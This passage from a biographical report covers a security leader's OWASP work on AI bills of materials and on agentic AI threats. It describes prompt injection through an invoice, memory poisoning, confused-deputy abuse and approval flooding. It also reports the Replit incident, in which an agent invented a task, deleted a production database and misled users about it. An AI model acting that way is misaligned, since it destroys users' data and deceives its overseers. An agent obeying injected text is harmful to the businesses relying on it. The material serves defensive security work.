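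Better evidence would have to come from the training process. Red Hat Research argues that developers can reliably capture some facts, such as a model's lineage and the characteristics of its training data, only while they are training or building it. According to Erfan and colleagues, the tool in *AIBoMGen* (2026) produces a signed AIBOM during training, with details of the datasets and hashes. The signature lets a buyer detect later changes to the record, but it doesn't show that the data was lawful or that the model is safe. This approach also can't help with the many models that developers have already trained and posted without such a record.

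### The transfer to OWASP

Oakley and Raidman contributed the tool to the OWASP GenAI Security Project in December 2025. The project said that the wider AI and security community should shape the tool's development, and that OWASP could offer open governance and closer work with the CycloneDX and SPDX communities. According to SC Media, users had also been asking for a neutral organization to look after it. Oakley was already contributing to OWASP's work on AI agents when the tool launched.

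The tool's web counter rose from 72 AIBOMs in an August 2025 copy of Aetheris AI's *AI SBOM Generator* to 3,085 on the OWASP site in April 2026, though the counter doesn't record how many people used the tool or what they did with the files. The number of contributors changed less, from three in the Aetheris AI copy of the code in October 2025 to four in the copy in OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP-AIBOM-Generator* in March 2026. Others may have worked on the GitHub version.

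The project also promised an *OWASP AIBOM Generation Handbook* when it announced the transfer, with an explanation of the tool's fields and advice on using AIBOMs for governance, compliance and incident response. The handbook had apparently not come out by July 2026, when the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP AIBOM Generator Initiative* still listed only the tool and the December announcement under "What's New".

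The GitHub page had no formal releases in June 2026 either, but development had continued. The version that Erfan and colleagues tested has fields for research papers and source-code repositories, which are not among the 29 fields in the 2025 documentation.

### Two AIBOM efforts at OWASP

OWASP also hosts a separate AIBOM Project, led by Aruneesh Salhotra, which is easy to confuse with Oakley's initiative. Friedman and Leiserson mention "several distinct community-led efforts" on AI transparency and AIBOM tools within OWASP. Salhotra's project has a broader plan. In November 2025, OWASP listed a guide to putting AIBOMs into practice and a review of AIBOM formats, both due in February 2026, followed by open-source tools in March. Oakley's initiative started with a working tool and planned the guidance afterward. If both carry out their plans, OWASP will have two sets of AIBOM guidance and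 tools.

It is less clear who leads the initiative behind the AIBOM Generator. According to her 2026 biography, Oakley co-leads OWASP's AIBOM work. However, an April 2026 copy of the tool's page on the project's main site, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP AIBOM Generator*, lists Sonu Kumar and Jason Ross, but not Oakley, under "Initiative Leads". That list may cover the whole GenAI Security Project, so it is weak evidence against her biography. She is probably one of the leads, but the initiative's own pages don't confirm it.

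## Work on AI agents, and her positions in 2026

An AIBOM lists what an AI system contains, but not what the system is allowed to do. Those permissions matter a great deal for an AI agent, which uses software tools to take actions such as sending an email or paying an invoice. Oakley started working on agents in November 2024, according to Stackforce, while the Tiger Team was still drafting its use cases. She has since contributed to three OWASP products on agents: a guide to threats, a training exercise called FinBot, and a list of the ten main risks.

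She gave her reasons to On Location With Sean Martin And Marco Ciappelli in April 2025. She argued that agents' autonomy amplifies risks organizations already have, such as poor authorization. She also complained that some AI products include as a feature remote code execution, which lets someone run code on another machine.

Mistaken access is much more dangerous with an AI agent than with an employee. An employee who is accidentally given access to salary files may never open them, but an agent with the same access might search them all in seconds because someone asked it a vague question, or because it read an email containing a stranger's instructions and followed them.

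Oakley expected agents to have AIBOMs too, since they run on language models, but an AIBOM wouldn't fix the permissions on the salary files.

### The guide to agentic threats

OWASP's guide *Agentic AI* (2025) is for people who build or defend agents. OWASP published the first version on February 17, 2025. Version 1.1, from December 2025, describes 17 threats and suggests defenses against each. It mostly leaves general software security to other OWASP guides.

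One of the guide's worked examples is an agent that processes employees' expense claims. The agent might store earlier claims and use them to judge what is normal. A dishonest employee could submit a series of slightly different false claims. The agent would flag them at first, but gradually come to treat the pattern as normal and approve it. Its term for this is memory poisoning. The defenses include checking what enters the agent's memory and keeping snapshots of it, so that the company can restore a clean version.

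The same agent might have access to financial records that employees can't see. If it doesn't check who is asking, an employee could use it to do something he isn't allowed to do himself. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. The remedy is to give the agent only the access it needs, and to check the employee's permissions before the agent acts.

Human approval doesn't necessarily solve these problems. An attacker could make the agent send a manager thousands of trivial requests, until the manager approves a large fraudulent payment without reading it. The guide recommends automating low-risk decisions and saving people's attention for high-risk ones. This should help, but only if the system sorts the requests correctly. An attacker would have a reason to make a risky payment look routine.

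The confused deputy fits Oakley's argument well, because it is an old access-control problem that agents make worse. Memory poisoning fits less well, because it relies on an agent learning from the claims it receives, which an expense program with fixed rules doesn't do. Better authorization alone therefore wouldn't remove the threat.

In the April 2025 interview, Oakley said the team planned to cover supply chains in an update. She and her colleagues were also about to use the guide at an OWASP event to look for threats in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Version 1.1 of the guide has an entry on supply-chain compromise that recommends AIBOMs as one defense. It also has a passage, probably left over from the first version, stating that the guide adds no new supply-chain threat. The new entry is close to Oakley's specialty, but the guide doesn't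 identify who wrote it.

Oakley was a major contributor to the guide but probably not one of its leaders. The acknowledgments in version 1.1 name John Sotiropoulos of the technology company Kainos and Ron F. Del Rosario of SAP as co-leads. Oakley is one of 12 "core" contributors, and another 25 people contributed. Stackforce calls her a co-lead of the guide, and SecureWorld's *About the Speaker* makes a similar claim. Her own Sessionize speaker profile and her siberX biography both list her as a "core contributor", which matches the acknowledgments.

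### FinBot

FinBot is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which participants attack a deliberately vulnerable system and earn a "flag" for each success. OWASP describes it as a "Juice Shop for Agentic AI", after its practice website, an online shop with many security holes. FinBot simulates a financial application in which AI agents handle a company's vendors and their invoices.

In *OWASP FinBot Lab*, Oakley and Modalavalasa (2026) give the example of an agent that approves a $50,000 invoice because the vendor wrote in the description that the chief financial officer had already approved it. The language model receives both the agent's instructions and the vendor's invoice as text, and it can't reliably identify which text to follow or treat as true. A safer system would check for the approval in the company's own records, which the vendor can't edit.

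According to Stackforce, Oakley began working on FinBot in July 2025. OWASP demonstrated it on August 12 in *Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF)* (2025). OWASP also showed FinBot at a hackathon during DEF CON 33, a large hacker convention held that month, where Oakley and Allie Howe were there to help participants build their own insecure agents.

The early version of FinBot focused on goal manipulation, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to achieve. OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (late April 2026) describes a much broader platform, with several agents that take on new vendors, look for fraud, process invoices and handle communications. Bad data from one vendor can spread to the company's administrative agents and to other customers of the platform. Participants can also see what happens when someone tampers with the MCP tools that an agent trusts. This is a supply-chain attack,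 so FinBot now overlaps with Oakley's earlier work.

Oakley co-created FinBot with Howe. OWASP's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application* names them as its creators and the leaders of the volunteer group behind it. OWASP's profile of Oakley calls her the "original creator", and SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, calls her the creator, but neither mentions Howe. OWASP's 2026 announcement also credits the wider community with building FinBot.

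It is hard to say how widely people use FinBot. Stackforce claims that universities and training programs have adopted it, but names none. Oakley and Venkata Sai Kishore Modalavalasa, chief architect at the AI security company Straiker, used it to teach a workshop at a SANS summit on April 21, 2026.

### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 10, 2025. Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025) reports that OWASP announced the list at the Black Hat Europe conference. The list is a shorter starting point than the guide's 17 threats. Oakley makes this case in OWASP's announcement (2025): "Security teams are asking where to start with agentic AI."

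The ten risks include hijacked goals, misused tools, excessive privileges and compromised supply chains. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most of them to real incidents or demonstrated attacks. Its example of "rogue agents" is an incident on the coding platform Replit. According to *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), an agent there invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it.

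No attacker was involved in that account, and better access control wouldn't have stopped the agent from inventing the task. But the agent could delete the database only because it had permission to, and a company can restrict an agent's permissions without understanding why the model went wrong. Oakley's view that agents amplify existing weaknesses therefore works better as advice on limiting damage than as an explanation of why agents misbehave.

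Sotiropoulos chaired the work on the Top 10, Keren Katz of the security company Tenable co-led it, and more than 100 people contributed. Oakley was very likely one of them. Sotiropoulos's slides list her among the nine core team members of the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that produced the list, and her OWASP profile says she contributed to it. Her quotation is weak evidence, because it appears among comments from companies welcoming the release. There is no public account of which parts she worked on.

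### Her post at SAP

It is unclear exactly when Oakley became a vice president at SAP. The Stackforce profile lists her move from director to vice president in April 2025, but at the end of that month she introduced herself to On Location's hosts as a senior director, a title that isn't in the profile. The speakers' bureau A-Speakers also calls her a senior director.

Most likely, she became a senior director by April 2025 and a vice president later that year, and her profile lists both posts under the newer title. She was a vice president by December 10, 2025, when OWASP used the title in its Top 10 announcement. Some older biographies, including those at SecureWorld and SC Media, still list her as a director.

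According to Stackforce, she leads the strategy for securing SAP's software and AI systems. She is responsible for building security into development, build pipelines and the use of open-source code. Her programs affect the work of about 40,000 engineers, who are not her own staff. Her AI work covers the security of machine-learning development, SAP's work on agents, and preparation for the EU AI Act and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. She probably wrote this description herself, and no outside source assesses the results.

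Kovacs (2026) reported in *SAP Confirms Cyberattack, Source Code Reportedly Compromised* on November 27, 2026, that SAP was investigating suspicious activity on GitHub. Hackers had reportedly used stolen employee tokens, which work much like passwords, to copy and alter source code. No evidence connects Oakley personally to the incident.

### Other positions in 2026

The Stackforce copy of her profile dates from about May 2026, judging by the time in role it lists for her current positions. It is the latest source for several of them.

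| Position | Start | Latest confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president of software and AI security, SAP | 2025 | About May 2026, Stackforce; April 21, 2026, Oakley and Modalavalasa |
| Core leadership team, OWASP GenAI Security Project | Not stated | 2026, CyberRisk Alliance |
| Co-lead, OWASP AIBOM initiative | December 2025 | About May 2026, Stackforce |
| Co-lead, FinBot | July 2025 | About May 2026, Stackforce |
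| Core team, OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | Not clear | About May 2026, Stackforce; January 2026, Sotiropoulos |
| Founding partner, AI Integrity and Safe Use Foundation | September 2024 | About May 2026, Stackforce |
| Advisory boards of siberX, Humint and SecTor | 2019, 2021 and 2023 | About May 2026, Stackforce |

The OWASP GenAI Security Project had more than 30,000 members by September 2026 (OWASP, 2026), so a place in its core leadership is a prominent volunteer role. According to her biographies, Oakley also co-leads the project's agentic work, and Stackforce dates this role to September 2025. But in December 2025 Sotiropoulos and colleagues named only Sotiropoulos and Del Rosario as co-leads of the Agentic Security Initiative. Oakley does co-lead FinBot, which is part of that initiative, and her biographies may be referring to FinBot by the initiative's name. Calling her a core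 team member who co-leads FinBot is safer.

The AI Integrity and Safe Use Foundation is a non-profit. According to Stackforce, it is developing a framework to help organizations build and buy secure and ethical AI. Oakley's siberX biography says it focuses on safe AI in critical infrastructure. She mentioned the foundation in her April 2025 interview, and several biographies call her a founding partner, but none of them mentions a finished framework.

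The profile is also the main source for her advisory work. She advises on SecTor's summit for security executives. She advised the company Tiebreaker AI from July 2024 to February 2025 and sat on SecureWorld's advisory council until June 2025. A-Speakers has represented her as a paid keynote speaker since January 2025.

Stackforce also lists independent research on AI governance and failures under the name Aelion Path, starting in January 2026. No first-hand source confirms this. There are no known changes to her roles from the second half of 2026, but volunteer and advisory posts often begin or end without an announcement.
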